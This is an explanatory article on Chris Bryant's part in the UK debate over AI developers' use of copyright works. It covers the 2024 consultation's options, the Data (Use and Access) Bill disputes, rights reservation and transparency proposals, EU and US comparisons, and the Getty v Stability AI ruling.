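# Chris Bryant on regulating AI developers' use of creative works in the UK

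## What was Chris Bryant's role in the UK dispute over AI and copyright?

Sir Chris Bryant, the Labour MP for Rhondda and Ogmore in south Wales, was the UK's minister for both the creative industries and data protection from July 2024 to September 2025. In those roles he answered in the House of Commons for the government's policy on copyright and artificial intelligence. The policy concerned training, in which an AI model learns from large amounts of text, images, sound or other data. Training usually involves copying that material, much of which belongs to writers, musicians, photographers, publishers and other copyright owners. The owners wanted AI developers to ask permission first and to pay. Developers wanted wide access without negotiating over each work, and some argued that the law already allowed what they were doing.

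### Offices held

Bryant took up the subject in opposition, as Labour's shadow minister for creative industries and digital from 2023. The Conservative government had backed away from a plan to loosen copyright law for AI developers and was trying to broker a voluntary code between the AI and creative industries. *AI and copyright* (2025), by the law firm Pinsent Masons, recounts that the talks broke down early in 2024. A couple of weeks later, on 27 February, Bryant spoke at the spring conference of the Independent Publishers Guild. According to the trade magazine The Bookseller, he suggested that copyright was arguably the most successful international trade deal ever signed, and said "it will be a mistake to dismantle it". He added that, without the code, somebody would have to work out a balance between encouraging innovation in AI and protecting publishers and authors. As reported, his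 remarks committed a future Labour government to very little, leaving open whether developers should need a licence and what they should disclose.

Labour won the general election that July, and Bryant became Minister of State for Creative Industries, Arts and Tourism in the culture department and Minister of State for Data Protection and Telecoms in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). His position hardly changed. Sixteen days into the job, he gave a speech on arts funding, which Luckhurst (2024) covered for The Stage in *We must embrace AI while ensuring artists still make a living*.

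Neither post covered AI, which was the responsibility of Feryal Clark, a junior minister in DSIT, the department run by the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. In a Commons statement on 18 December 2024, Bryant told MPs that the policy was joint work between the two departments and the Intellectual Property Office, with Clark responsible for AI and himself for the creative industries. The statement appears in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an extract from Hansard, the official record of debates. Because he held both posts, Bryant sometimes gave much the same speech for different departments. "I am a DSIT Minister today", he began on 12 February 2025, in a debate collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), before remarking how much it felt like the creative industries debate two weeks earlier.

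This arrangement makes it easy to mistake departmental text for Bryant's own opinion. In a written statement of 17 December 2024, Bryant (2024) announced the government's consultation on copyright and AI. But whole sentences match the ministerial foreword to the consultation paper, and the copy in UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024) carries DSIT's name, with a linked statement by the science minister, Lord Vallance, in the House of Lords, so it is safer to read Bryant's statement as government policy. His unscripted replies to MPs are better evidence of his own views, though he was still speaking for the government.

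He left both posts on 6 September 2025 to become trade minister, before the government published its conclusions on copyright in March 2026. On 20 July 2026 he entered the cabinet of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, as Northern Ireland Secretary.

### How UK copyright law applies to training

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright owner the right to authorise or forbid certain acts, including copying the work. Anyone else who wants to copy it needs a licence (permission on agreed terms, usually for payment) unless an exception in the Act covers the use. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a developer does not infringe simply because a model has picked up facts from a newspaper. However, copying the newspaper to train the model may infringe if the developer has no licence and no exception applies.

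The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces how works are copied at each stage of AI development. A developer who downloads a dataset in the UK copies everything in it. Cleaning and compressing the data can produce more copies, because the Act covers copies in any medium, though it is debated whether heavily compressed data still holds the original creative expression. Training may involve further copies. Each copy needs a licence or an exception, and developers have pointed to two exceptions. One covers temporary copies, and the other covers text and data mining, which lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. The existing UK text and data mining exception extends only to non-commercial research, so it is little help to a company building a commercial product.

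Because copyright is territorial, all of this governs only copying inside the UK. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States, where they rely on fair use, a defence to infringement that courts apply case by case. A British copyright owner might instead argue that the finished model is itself an infringing copy imported into the UK. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the first UK ruling on copyright and AI training, the High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be such a copy, but only if it contains or reproduces the work. Getty had no evidence that Stability's image generator did, and lost on that point. The ruling was under appeal in March 2026.

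Bryant told the Commons on 18 December 2024 that the application of copyright law to AI training was "fiercely disputed". Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, replied that there was no uncertainty and that commercial firms must license the data they use. Collins seems to have had the stronger case on copying done in the UK, since the government's own consultation paper starts from the rule that training copies need a licence unless an exception applies. The harder questions were about training done abroad and what a trained model contains.

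Owners mostly have to enforce these rights themselves, by suing in the civil courts. Pinsent Masons reports that Bryant told MPs that owners could sue over infringement and prosecutors could also act, and that ministers would neither change those rules nor enforce them themselves. In a speech on 23 April 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025), he called the system robust but conceded that it was easier to use for "those who have lawyers and cash". Individual creators had written to him that they could see how Getty Images might go to court, but not how they could do the same after posting a few works online to advertise themselves. Collecting societies, which manage rights for many owners at once, partly solve this problem.

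### The consultation's four options

The consultation opened on 17 December 2024, ran for ten weeks and drew 11,520 responses. The Intellectual Property Office's consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (2024), sets out three objectives: copyright owners should control the use of their works and be able to seek payment, developers should have easy and lawful access to large volumes of material, and both should have more transparency about what goes into models and what comes out. It also compares four options.

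- Option 0 was to leave the law alone. The government thought this would prolong the dispute and leave small firms facing the most legal risk.
- Option 1 was to require a licence in every case. Firms offering AI services in the UK could not escape the rule by training abroad. The government expected this to drive AI development away and perhaps keep some of the most capable models out of the UK, without necessarily producing more licensing.
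- Option 2 was a broad data mining exception, open to commercial users, with few or no restrictions. Singapore has an exception of this kind, and fair use can have a similar effect in the United States. Developers would gain, but owners could neither control the use of their works nor charge for it.
- Option 3 was a data mining exception from which owners could opt out, with transparency measures to support it. This was the option the government preferred.

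Copying works in the UK for commercial AI training already required a licence in most cases, so the main change under option 1 was that the requirement would also have covered models trained abroad. Option 3 would have reversed the existing default, under which an owner who does nothing keeps the right to refuse. Developers could have used a work without a licence unless its owner had made a rights reservation, a statement that the work may not be used for training.

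The exception in option 3 would have let developers mine works for any purpose, including a commercial one, if they had lawful access to them. This covered material on the open internet and material behind a subscription, where the owner could charge for access. A developer who copied a work after its owner had reserved their rights would have infringed copyright. The proposal was modelled on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, although the government admitted that it was unclear how well the EU's opt-out worked or whether it had led to more licensing. Bryant insisted that the exception would go ahead only alongside a workable system for reserving rights. In March 2026 the government gave up its preference for option 3.

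Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister who replied to Bryant's December statement, complained that the government had "already picked one side in this debate". Bryant denied this and said he wanted AI firms to work in Britain with legal security, using British material that they had licensed and paid for. But the consultation had named the government's preferred option at its launch, which left it open to Spencer's charge. Much of the anger that followed fell on Bryant because he was the minister defending the plans in the Commons. On 27 January 2025, the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart told him that he had "united every creative sector in opposition to his plans", in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025).

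### The Data Bill, October 2024 to June 2025

The same argument came to dominate a bill that the government had not intended to be about copyright. Ministers introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024, according to the Hansard references annexed to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, and it reached the Commons on 6 February 2025 with new clauses on AI and copyright. These were the first of the Kidron amendments, a series of changes led by the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron to impose or prepare transparency duties on AI developers. The government removed them in the Commons committee in March, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms inch closer but Govt fails to defuse AI row*. Both Houses must agree on the same text, so the bill then went back and forth. On 12 May peers passed a new transparency amendment by 272 votes to 125, according to the data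 protection consultancy The DPO Centre (2025). The Commons rejected it on 14 May, and the Houses disagreed again on 19 and 22 May. On 2 June peers voted by 242 to 116, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025), for a narrower Kidron amendment calling for a ministerial statement and a draft bill, as set out in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). MPs rejected it the next day by 317 to 185, as the Labour MP Vaz (2025) recorded, and peers insisted on it by 221 to 116 on 4 June, according to Church in Parliament. On 10 June Bryant asked the Commons to reject it once more, on the government's view that copyright needed separate legislation, but he offered concessions, which the Lords accepted on 11 June. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June. It gave ministers nine months, instead of the twelve first proposed, to publish an economic impact assessment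 and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, with a progress statement due after six months.

### Aims, and a declared interest

Bryant's general aims stayed much the same throughout. He set them out most fully on 23 April 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where he listed points he thought everyone agreed on. He said that creators deserve to be paid, on the principle of an honest day's pay for an honest day's work, and that training on pirated material is "patently wrong". He also said nobody should call the creative industries luddites, citing his recent visit to Ninja Theory, a Cambridge games company that uses AI all day, and his meetings at the London Book Fair with publishers keen to license their books to AI firms. The previous December, he had told MPs that more than 38% of creative businesses already used AI.

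He also thought both sectors could gain, and in December he spoke of "a potential win-win solution". In his view, licensing would give creators a new source of income and developers good material and legal security. On 27 January 2025 he promised that the government's eventual legislation would not "undermine or water down" copyright. He had told the publishers something similar a year earlier.

Few people in the dispute objected to these aims, but the aims didn't determine which policy to choose, since supporters of compulsory licensing and of the opt-out could accept all of them. Bryant decided against the stricter course of simply reinforcing copyright because of how he expected companies to respond. He warned in the January debate that developers would train overseas on British work and pay nothing for it. His critics could share his aims and still doubt that an exception in the UK would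 change where companies trained. The government itself conceded in March 2026 that it was uncertain how far copyright reform would bring significant AI investment to the UK.

Bryant had a personal stake in the dispute as the author of biographies and several works of history. In January 2025 he told the Commons that two film companies held options on books of his, and on 23 April he declared an interest as an author and a member of the Society of Authors. He said newspapers had noted that his own work was among the material scraped when Meta used the Library Genesis dataset, a vast collection of pirated books. His interest, if anything, aligned him with rights holders, but he was defending a proposal that most of them opposed. The Society of Authors told the consultation that the government's options were themselves "creating uncertainty" and harming the market for licences.

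His case also shows a gap in the law. If Meta copied the books in the United States, UK copyright law does not cover that copying. Under the High Court's reasoning in the Getty case, a claim in Britain against the finished model would need evidence that the model still contains the books.

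## How did Bryant want creators to control and be paid for the use of their work?

Bryant wanted AI developers to pay for creative works through licences, and he expected that giving owners a simple way to reserve their rights would lead to those licences. An owner would attach a rights reservation that software could read to a work. A developer who wanted the work would then have to ask for it and agree a price. On 12 February 2025, Bryant told MPs in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) that a simple tool of this kind "would lead to a new system of remuneration".

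Creators who reserved their rights might still not be paid. A developer could ignore the reservation or train on other material instead. A reservation under UK law also does little to restrict a company that does its copying in the United States.

### Robots.txt and fingerprinting

Website owners can already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers not to visit some or all of their pages. Bryant said in the same debate that it did not work. He said that using it "effectively means that a person is wiped from the internet" and that many people found it far too technical.

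In his Westminster Hall speech of 23 April, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Bryant said that creators who post work online to attract clients had told him they did not want to disappear from the internet. Search engines also use crawlers, so if a photographer blocks all crawlers, clients will not find the pictures.

Bryant overstated this a little. A robots.txt file can name particular crawlers, so a site can refuse one that gathers training data and still admit one that serves a search engine. But the photographer has to know which crawlers to name, and the method fails if a company uses the same crawler for both jobs. The file applies to a website rather than a picture, so photographers do not control it when their work appears on a social network or a client's site. Crawlers can also ignore the file.

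Newspapers faced a similar difficulty. Sir John Whittingdale, the Conservative MP who had taken an earlier version of the Data Bill through the Commons, said in the February debate that publishers need search engines to be able to find their articles, but that collecting those articles for AI training was a different activity.

Bryant's alternative was "fingerprinting", an idea he took up from the Labour MP James Frith. He used the word "for want of a better term" and did not describe a particular product. In general, a digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. Software can use it to recognise the same picture or recording under another name or on another site. A register could hold the fingerprints and each owner's terms. Developers would check the files they had collected against it, then remove the matches or pay for them. The photographer could stay visible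 to search engines, and the reservation would still apply when the picture appeared on another site.

In Bryant's version the owner could refuse or could allow training "once you've remunerated me". Visual artists might do this through their collecting society, DACS, and musicians through their record labels. He thought such a system could "get us to the licensing of 60%, 70% or 80%". He did not say whether he meant a share of all works, of creators or of the material developers use, which would be very different measures. He seems to have hoped that licensing would become normal, even if not universal. He also did not say what would happen to the work of people who never registered a choice. The government's preferred exception would have let developers use that work.

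On 23 April Bryant accepted that no technical solution existed and said he was determined to make one happen. He wanted to deliver it "over the next 12 to 18 months", by October 2026 at the latest. The work started slowly. In February he had announced two working groups of creative and AI companies, one on transparency and one on rights reservation, but on 14 May, according to Hansard, he was still telling MPs that he wanted to bring people back for two working parties once Parliament had finished with the Data Bill.

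The task had also become more complicated. Bryant said that day that "word, image, music and sound will all probably need different technical solutions". He also hoped for something that would let every rights holder protect their work easily and cheaply on all AI platforms used in the UK. Both are possible if creators use one simple form and different methods operate behind it. For example, software can recognise a recording from its sound, but a passage of text is harder to recognise once someone has translated or paraphrased it. Developers would have to support all of these methods, and Bryant never explained what would make them do so.

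### The condition on the exception

From the start, Bryant made the proposed text and data mining exception depend on a working system for creators to reserve their rights. On 18 December 2024, Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data, wrote that ministers might go ahead without checking whether rights reservation worked. Bryant himself raised and rejected that concern in the Commons the same day, as Parallel Parliament records: "We will proceed only if there is a proper system of rights reservation."

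Bryant's promise was firm, but he did not say who would decide whether a system was "proper" or how many developers would have to obey it. He also said the government would not write the technical solution, which the two sides would have to develop together. AI companies had a reason to help, since a working system would clear the way for the exception, but they had less reason to make it easy for owners to refuse. In May, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, told him she did not believe large technology platforms had the right incentives to develop a suitable tool.

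Whittingdale opposed opt-outs in principle. He also said that the European Union's opt-out did not work and nobody could enforce it, so a workable one "would be a first". He asked Bryant to confirm that the government would not proceed without a viable technical system that owners could enforce. Bryant replied that he "completely and utterly" agreed and that this was "our settled view".

That reply dealt only with the practical objection, since owners would still have to use the tool, however good it was, to keep control of their work. A photographer who had never heard of the scheme would lose control of their pictures. In the same debate, the Liberal Democrat MP Max Wilkinson argued for an opt-in system, in which developers could use a work only after the owner had agreed. Bryant's condition that the tool must work could not settle whether owners should have to use it at all.

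On 14 May Bryant told MPs that he had been "keen to avoid the term 'opt-out'" and preferred "rights reservation", since the package depended on giving owners more control. He conceded that some people would think he was splitting hairs. The terms do differ, because a rights reservation is a statement an owner makes, while an opt-out describes what the law assumes if the owner makes none. But the creative industries were objecting to that assumption, which "opt-out" described more accurately and Bryant's preferred term made less clear. Kyle used "opt-out" the following week, and so did the government in its 2026 report.

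Many AI developers said that exceptions would support innovation in Britain, and others mentioned benefits for universities and scientists, according to the UK government's later summary. Frontier models need billions of pieces of training material, far more than a company could negotiate over one by one. Firms can also train models abroad, and the government named the European Union, Japan and the United States as places where they might not need to negotiate licences.

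However, some people in the AI and research sectors also disliked the government's version, because they thought it would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries. Bryant's condition made this worse for them, because the easier it became to reserve rights, the more owners would do so, and the less material developers could use under the exception. If licensing had reached 80% of the works developers wanted, the exception would have applied to only the remaining fifth. A weak tool for reserving rights would have kept the exception valuable to developers but been unacceptable to creators, so it is hard to see a version that would have pleased both.

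By May ministers were backing away from the opt-out. On the 14th an MP asked whether it was still the government's preferred approach, and Bryant answered that ministers were "open-minded" about the consultation responses. A Labour colleague then read out an Observer report in which a source close to Kyle said the opt-out was no longer Kyle's preferred option, and asked Bryant to confirm it. Bryant repeated that everything depended on whether the package could protect creators' rights more effectively, and that the government had an open mind.

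Kyle's admission was clearer. On 22 May the technology secretary told the Commons that he had thought opting out might bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case". According to Hansard, Bryant read this out on 3 June as evidence that the government had listened, but he gave no verdict of his own on the opt-out. In December Bryant had said that the exception would fail if nobody could build the tool, whereas Kyle gave up on it as a compromise because the two sides would not accept it.

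### Why developers might pay

Bryant's main argument for licensing was that the best AI would be built on premium content, and "you cannot get premium content without paying for premium ...". He told MPs this on 13 May 2025 (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Grassroots music venues*, 2025). He also said it was not for the government to give away other people's labour for free.

The next day he gave the Commons the example of publishers such as Taylor & Francis, which produces academic books and journals. They wanted AI companies to pay them, and they also wanted the systems to have current information. Somebody who asked an AI system about immunotherapy should get the latest research, he said, not material that was several years old or from a dodgy source. Newspapers were already selling licences too. In December he had named Associated Newspapers and The Washington Post, and in April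 he said that newspapers behind a paywall had found it easier to make such deals.

Paywalls matter a good deal to this argument. A developer cannot easily get new research behind a publisher's subscription without paying, but a photographer who advertises online has already put the pictures where a crawler can reach them, however good they are. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, challenged Bryant on this in the 14 May debate, saying that some developers were pretending to negotiate licences with the owners whose works they were scraping. Meta's use of pirated books, including Bryant's own, also suggests that a company may want high-quality material and still not pay for it.

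Bryant acknowledged on 14 May that publishers, music labels and others had made their deals under existing law. Licensing could therefore grow without the exception, and owners had reason to fear that allowing free use by default would weaken their position in negotiations. The deals support the creative industries' view that the law was not preventing a licensing market, although they do not show that licensing could cover everything a large model needs.

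In June Bryant told MPs that people had often pointed out to him that "we got from Napster to Spotify". Napster, launched in 1999, was a file-sharing service through which people swapped songs without paying, while Spotify pays for licences to stream music. Bryant wanted AI to make a similar move, or to reach "something even better than Spotify", but admitted that he was not sure how to get there. One clue, which he did not mention, is that record companies had successfully sued Napster in the United States before licensed streaming took over. They had a court ruling in their favour when they negotiated, which British creators lacked against AI companies that trained abroad.

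Spotify is also an awkward model for paying individuals, as Bryant knew. Streaming had replaced piracy with licences, but many musicians were still unhappy with their share. In the February debate he read out a text message from a well-known tenor, who used to receive an advance worth two or three concert fees for a CD and now got "effectively zero". In his May evidence he said he wanted better pay for songwriters and session musicians. He also wanted record labels to write off the old debts of artists who had signed before streaming existed.

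Bryant saw early on that AI licences might do the same. When he mentioned the newspaper deals in December 2024, he wondered aloud whether any of the money was reaching the journalists who wrote the articles. He suggested that the rights reservation system might address this. But such a system shows whether a developer may use a work, while how a newspaper shares the money with its staff depends on their contracts.

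### The Creative Content Exchange

The government's most concrete idea for supporting licensing was the Creative Content Exchange, a proposed marketplace for creative material. The culture department included it in its plan for the creative industries, published on 23 June 2025. Two weeks later Baroness Vadera, who co-chaired the taskforce behind the plan, explained the exchange to MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Creative Industries Sector Plan* (2025).

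In Vadera's account, owners would place digital copies of their material on a secure platform and keep control of it. The Royal Shakespeare Company, for instance, might digitise its thousands of costumes. Buyers, such as AI companies or other creative businesses, could search the platform and make offers, which owners could refuse. Selling together would give small owners more bargaining power and let them see what similar material was worth. Taking part would be voluntary. Vadera expected a private company to run the exchange eventually, with some early government support.

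Bryant described it to the same committee as "effectively an answer to the licensing question". He used "license" to mean both allowing a use and being paid for it. He compared the scheme to a stock exchange for data, through which museums, galleries and individual artists could find out what their collections were worth. A collecting society such as DACS might join, though he thought it would want to consult its artists first. He thought any artist should be free to stay out for fear that AI would produce work "that replicates me in the market".

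Bryant called the scheme "very embryonic" and "only in the first trimester". Damian Hinds, a Conservative member of the committee, asked why companies that wanted to run a data exchange needed the government at all. Bryant said he had asked some of them the same question the day before, and that they wanted to know whether any laws stood in their way and what the government would do with its own data. Dinenage recalled that an earlier government had tried a copyright hub in 2013, which closed soon after launch. Alastair Jones, the culture department official who appeared with Bryant, agreed the concept was similar but thought the possible uses of data were now clearer.

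Vadera identified the more basic problem that nobody can sell material others may scrape for free. She wanted legislation to clarify the law. Until then, the exchange looked most promising for things that were not yet online, such as the costumes, because developers could not get them any other way. It offered much less to the photographer whose portfolio was already on the open web.

Bryant saw signs of a wider market for creative works. He told the committee that at the start of 2025 he had expected AI to consist of five or six huge general-purpose models, but he now thought the future lay more in closed, specialised systems, such as one for a law firm or one for music. If he was right, more buyers would have a use for a particular collection. He still expected these systems to draw partly on the large models, so owners would still need a solution for the works used in those models.

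### What the government decided in March 2026

The government published its conclusions on 18 March 2026. It no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, which most respondents to the consultation had rejected. It promised to gather more evidence and consider other approaches, so a narrower exception remained possible.

Most of the responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many used or adapted template letters. They are good evidence of how strongly creators opposed the plan, but weaker evidence of what people who use AI would have wanted. The government also could not tell how an exception would affect the licensing market, because most training was likely to happen in the countries with the most permissive laws. This bears directly on Bryant's reasoning, because a British exception or reservation system might then not determine whether a developer paid.

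The government found that the market for technical tools was developing rapidly, including standards for web crawlers. But the existing tools did not meet every rights holder's needs, and there were problems with adoption and compliance. By then, eleven of the 12 to 18 months that Bryant had allowed had passed. Ministers decided to encourage good practice and the use of tools produced by the market, and to keep reviewing whether regulation was needed. Their approach was much the same as in December 2024, when Bryant left the two sides to find a solution, but an exception no longer depended on the result.

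The government also chose not to intervene in licensing for the time being. Many respondents to its consultation agreed, and creative businesses wanted it to focus on making developers disclose what they used, believing that licences would follow. The licensing market was growing, but companies published so little about their deals that officials could not fully assess the effects. Some respondents shared Bryant's worry that large organisations would benefit more than individuals and small firms.

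The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave licensing a more central place. In a report published by UK Parliament (2026) the same month, it described two possible futures for the country. In the first, the UK became a world leader in responsible AI based on licensing. The committee also examined how to ensure that individual creators and performers benefited.

The Creative Content Exchange survived in the government's plans, as one of the ways it would explore to improve "access to valuable datasets".

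## What did Bryant want AI developers to disclose, and how did the EU and US compare?

Bryant wanted AI developers to disclose which works they had used in training and how they had obtained them. This is usually called input transparency. UK law did not require it when he became a minister, and still did not in March 2026.

In his Commons statement of 18 December 2024, he also said that consumers should know whether a person or an AI model had made a book or song, and "whose content helped generate it in the first place". The second is harder to disclose, because a model learns from billions of items and its developer usually cannot trace an output to a few of them. Later in the session he read out lyrics that an AI company had produced for him in the style of Adele and asked, "Does Adele know that her material has been used?" The model had probably trained on her lyrics, but it could also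 have learned her style from reviews or imitations, and only the developer's records would show which.

### Why disclosure came first

On 14 May 2025, according to Hansard, Bryant told MPs that transparency "is essential to the issue of licensing", and that licensing was essential to payment. Songwriters cannot bill a developer if they do not know it has used their songs, and the developer has little reason to pay if nobody will notice. In an earlier exchange, which Whittingdale published on his website, Bryant said creators should know when developers used their works so that they could refuse or be properly paid.

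A songwriter will find it hard to refuse once training is over, because developers cannot easily remove one song from a finished model. Disclosure after training can still help the songwriter claim payment or refuse next time. To refuse in advance, the songwriter would also need the rights reservation system that Bryant hoped for.

Whittingdale had asked Bryant to legislate on transparency whatever happened to the rest of the consultation. Bryant answered that the government had presented a package, which made transparency conditional on a new exception that the creative industries opposed. According to the UK government's March 2026 report, those industries generally wanted disclosure under existing law, whether or not ministers created the exception.

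### What a list of web addresses would show

On 23 April 2025, Bryant called transparency "vital but not simple", crediting the idea to Ben Spencer. According to Parallel Parliament, he saw no point in a developer "dumping a list of millions or billions of URLs" on a website, and said such a list would hardly be usable even if it were updated weekly.

Suppose a record label has released a songwriter's song. The lyrics are on a dozen websites, the recording is on YouTube, and fans have posted their own versions. A developer publishes the address of every page its crawler has visited. The songwriter can search the list for the pages she knows about and for any address that includes the song's title. If she finds a lyrics page, she knows the crawler fetched it and has a reason to write to the developer.

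She still does not know whether the developer kept the page when it cleaned its data, or which model it trained on the result. She will probably miss the fans' versions, because video addresses are usually strings of random characters. If the developer took the song from a dataset that somebody else compiled, the crawler's list may not include it. She also has to work out whose rights are at stake. If she owns the words and tune and the label owns the recording, a copy of the lyrics page involves only her rights, while a copy of the recording also involves the label's.

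The length of the list, which Bryant emphasised, is the smaller problem because software can search a billion addresses quickly. A newspaper that publishes everything on its own website could soon count how many of its pages a crawler had taken. Bryant was right about the songwriter but too sweeping about everyone else. Individuals whose work is scattered across other people's sites would gain least from the list, and he said he was most worried about them.

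Bryant thought somebody could make a living from an app that solved the problem. Such an app could compare the songwriter's recording with a developer's files, but only if the developer gave it access to them.

### Different detail for different works

Bryant told MPs on 3 June that a prominent figure in music had explained to him "in granular detail" what transparency would require in that industry, and had added that publishing would be completely different. Hansard does not record the details. In general, though, commercial recordings and books have standard identifying codes. Many photographs have none, and websites often strip out the photographer's name when they process a picture. A rule requiring developers to list identifying codes would therefore work much better for record labels than for photographers.

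More than 90% of those who answered the consultation's question agreed that developers should disclose their sources, according to the UK government, but they disagreed about the details. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, wanted file names, digital identifiers and the names of the publishers whose material developers had scraped. Developers replied that one item can contain several works with different owners, that reliable ownership records often do not exist, and that they do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, feared that small firms could not afford the manual checking. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, said that proper documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools.

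Some respondents proposed two levels of disclosure. Developers would publish a list of the datasets they had used, and a copyright owner who suspected a specific breach could ask about individual works, much as people can already ask a company what personal data it holds on them. This would suit the songwriter better than a list of addresses, because she could ask about her song by name and the developer would have to search for it. It would also avoid most of what Bryant disliked about a huge public list. However, developers would need to keep detailed records, and some of them thought even that was too burdensome.

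Bryant also argued that disclosure rules without enforcement "will not make the blindest bit of difference". Arguing against the Kidron amendments on 3 June, he asked what would happen if companies refused to provide the information, and whether Parliament would have to create a new offence. Dinenage agreed with him that copyright law was robust, "but it is being ignored". Bryant's point about enforcement was sound, but it was a reason to write penalties into a disclosure law, and the government was not proposing such a law at the time.

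### The EU's training-data summary

Bryant complained in April 2025 that the European Union "theoretically" had transparency rules but had not come up with a system that was proportionate, effective and usable. The complaint was fair at the time, because the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 but the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and image generators, did not take effect until August 2025.

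One of these duties is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by finding and respecting rights reservations. Another is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the material used in training. The summary should be comprehensive enough to help owners enforce their rights, but it does not have to list every work. Both duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including a British or American one.

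The European Commission's AI Office published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, three months after Bryant's speech. As the UK government describes it, developers must state the types of data they used, such as text or video, how much of each they used and when they acquired it. They must identify the main public datasets, name their crawlers and explain what the crawlers collected. They must also describe how they dealt with rights reservations, though they may withhold trade secrets. For scraped material, the template requires developers to name the websites that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%, with a shorter list for small companies.

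The template addresses Bryant's complaint about bulk, since a list of websites is far shorter than a list of pages. A newspaper can look for its own site, and the songwriter can see whether a developer drew heavily on a big lyrics site. But she cannot tell whether her song was used, and if it was on a small site, that site may not appear. So the EU's system is now proportionate and reasonably usable, but it gives an individual creator only a starting point for further questions. The creative industries had mostly expected the system to be ineffective, though they gave their views before the template existed.

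The AI Office is responsible for enforcement. Under the timetable in the Act, the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The power to fine partly meets Bryant's demand for enforcement, but the fines would not go to creators, so a songwriter who wanted compensation would still have to sue for copyright infringement. The UK government noted in March 2026 that the EU was already reviewing its transparency rules.

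### Fair use and disclosure in the United States

In the May debate, a Labour MP said people in the industry feared American fair use might creep into British practice. Bryant replied that the two systems were different and that "it is for us to develop our own copyright law". He added that Charles Dickens had felt less protected in the United States than at home, and warned that courts in different countries might reach different conclusions about AI.

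American courts have so far disagreed. In June 2025, in Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Meta won a similar case, Kadrey v Meta, in June 2025, but both decisions depended on the facts before the court, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

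Copyright owners had a clearer success on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' rival service, Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasised it was not deciding a generative AI case, so Mills's reading of the ruling, that fair use fails wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, is probably too broad. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, CCIA, describes the lawsuits against OpenAI as the most important test still to come. On 5 November, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) concluded that the law on AI training remained unsettled.

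Bryant feared that strict British rules would lead developers to train their models abroad. These cases matter to his argument because developers will have less reason to prefer the United States if American courts narrow fair use.

In December 2024, Bryant cited Tennessee and California for their laws on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, not for disclosure of training data. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including who owns them, whether they contain copyright material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A songwriter could find out from the summary whether a company had paid for any of its data, but probably not whether it had used her song. The law has no specific rules on web crawlers.

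### Models trained abroad

Bryant warned in the December statement that if the UK required explicit permission for all training, foreign developers would carry on training with British works accessed overseas but might not be able to offer the resulting models in the UK. British creators would gain nothing, and British companies would lose tools that their competitors had.

The two parts of this warning depend on different rules. A law that covered only copying in Britain might push training abroad, but developers could still offer their models in Britain. Only a law that also covered models trained elsewhere, as option 1 in the consultation would have done, could keep them out. Some developers might then buy licences to stay in the British market, as many creators wanted. In its 2026 report, the government accepted that this could happen, but thought that other developers might withdraw,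 delay their models or offer fewer features. This would affect start-ups that build products on the large models, among others. The government described the effects as uncertain.

Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, thought that no British regime could work. He told Bryant that "it will only take one rogue jurisdiction" to let a machine scrape everybody's material, and the internet would then make the results available everywhere. Bryant disagreed, saying that a developer might train a model elsewhere, but a model brought into the country "still falls under UK legislation" (Lewis 2024, in *DCMS*).

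The High Court tested that idea in November 2025, in Getty Images v Stability AI. During the trial Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training. It admitted that it had no evidence that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an article while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy.

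Getty lost because an infringing copy has to contain or reproduce the work. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, record patterns. Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", according to a passage quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025). It made no difference that developers had copied Getty's pictures while making the model.

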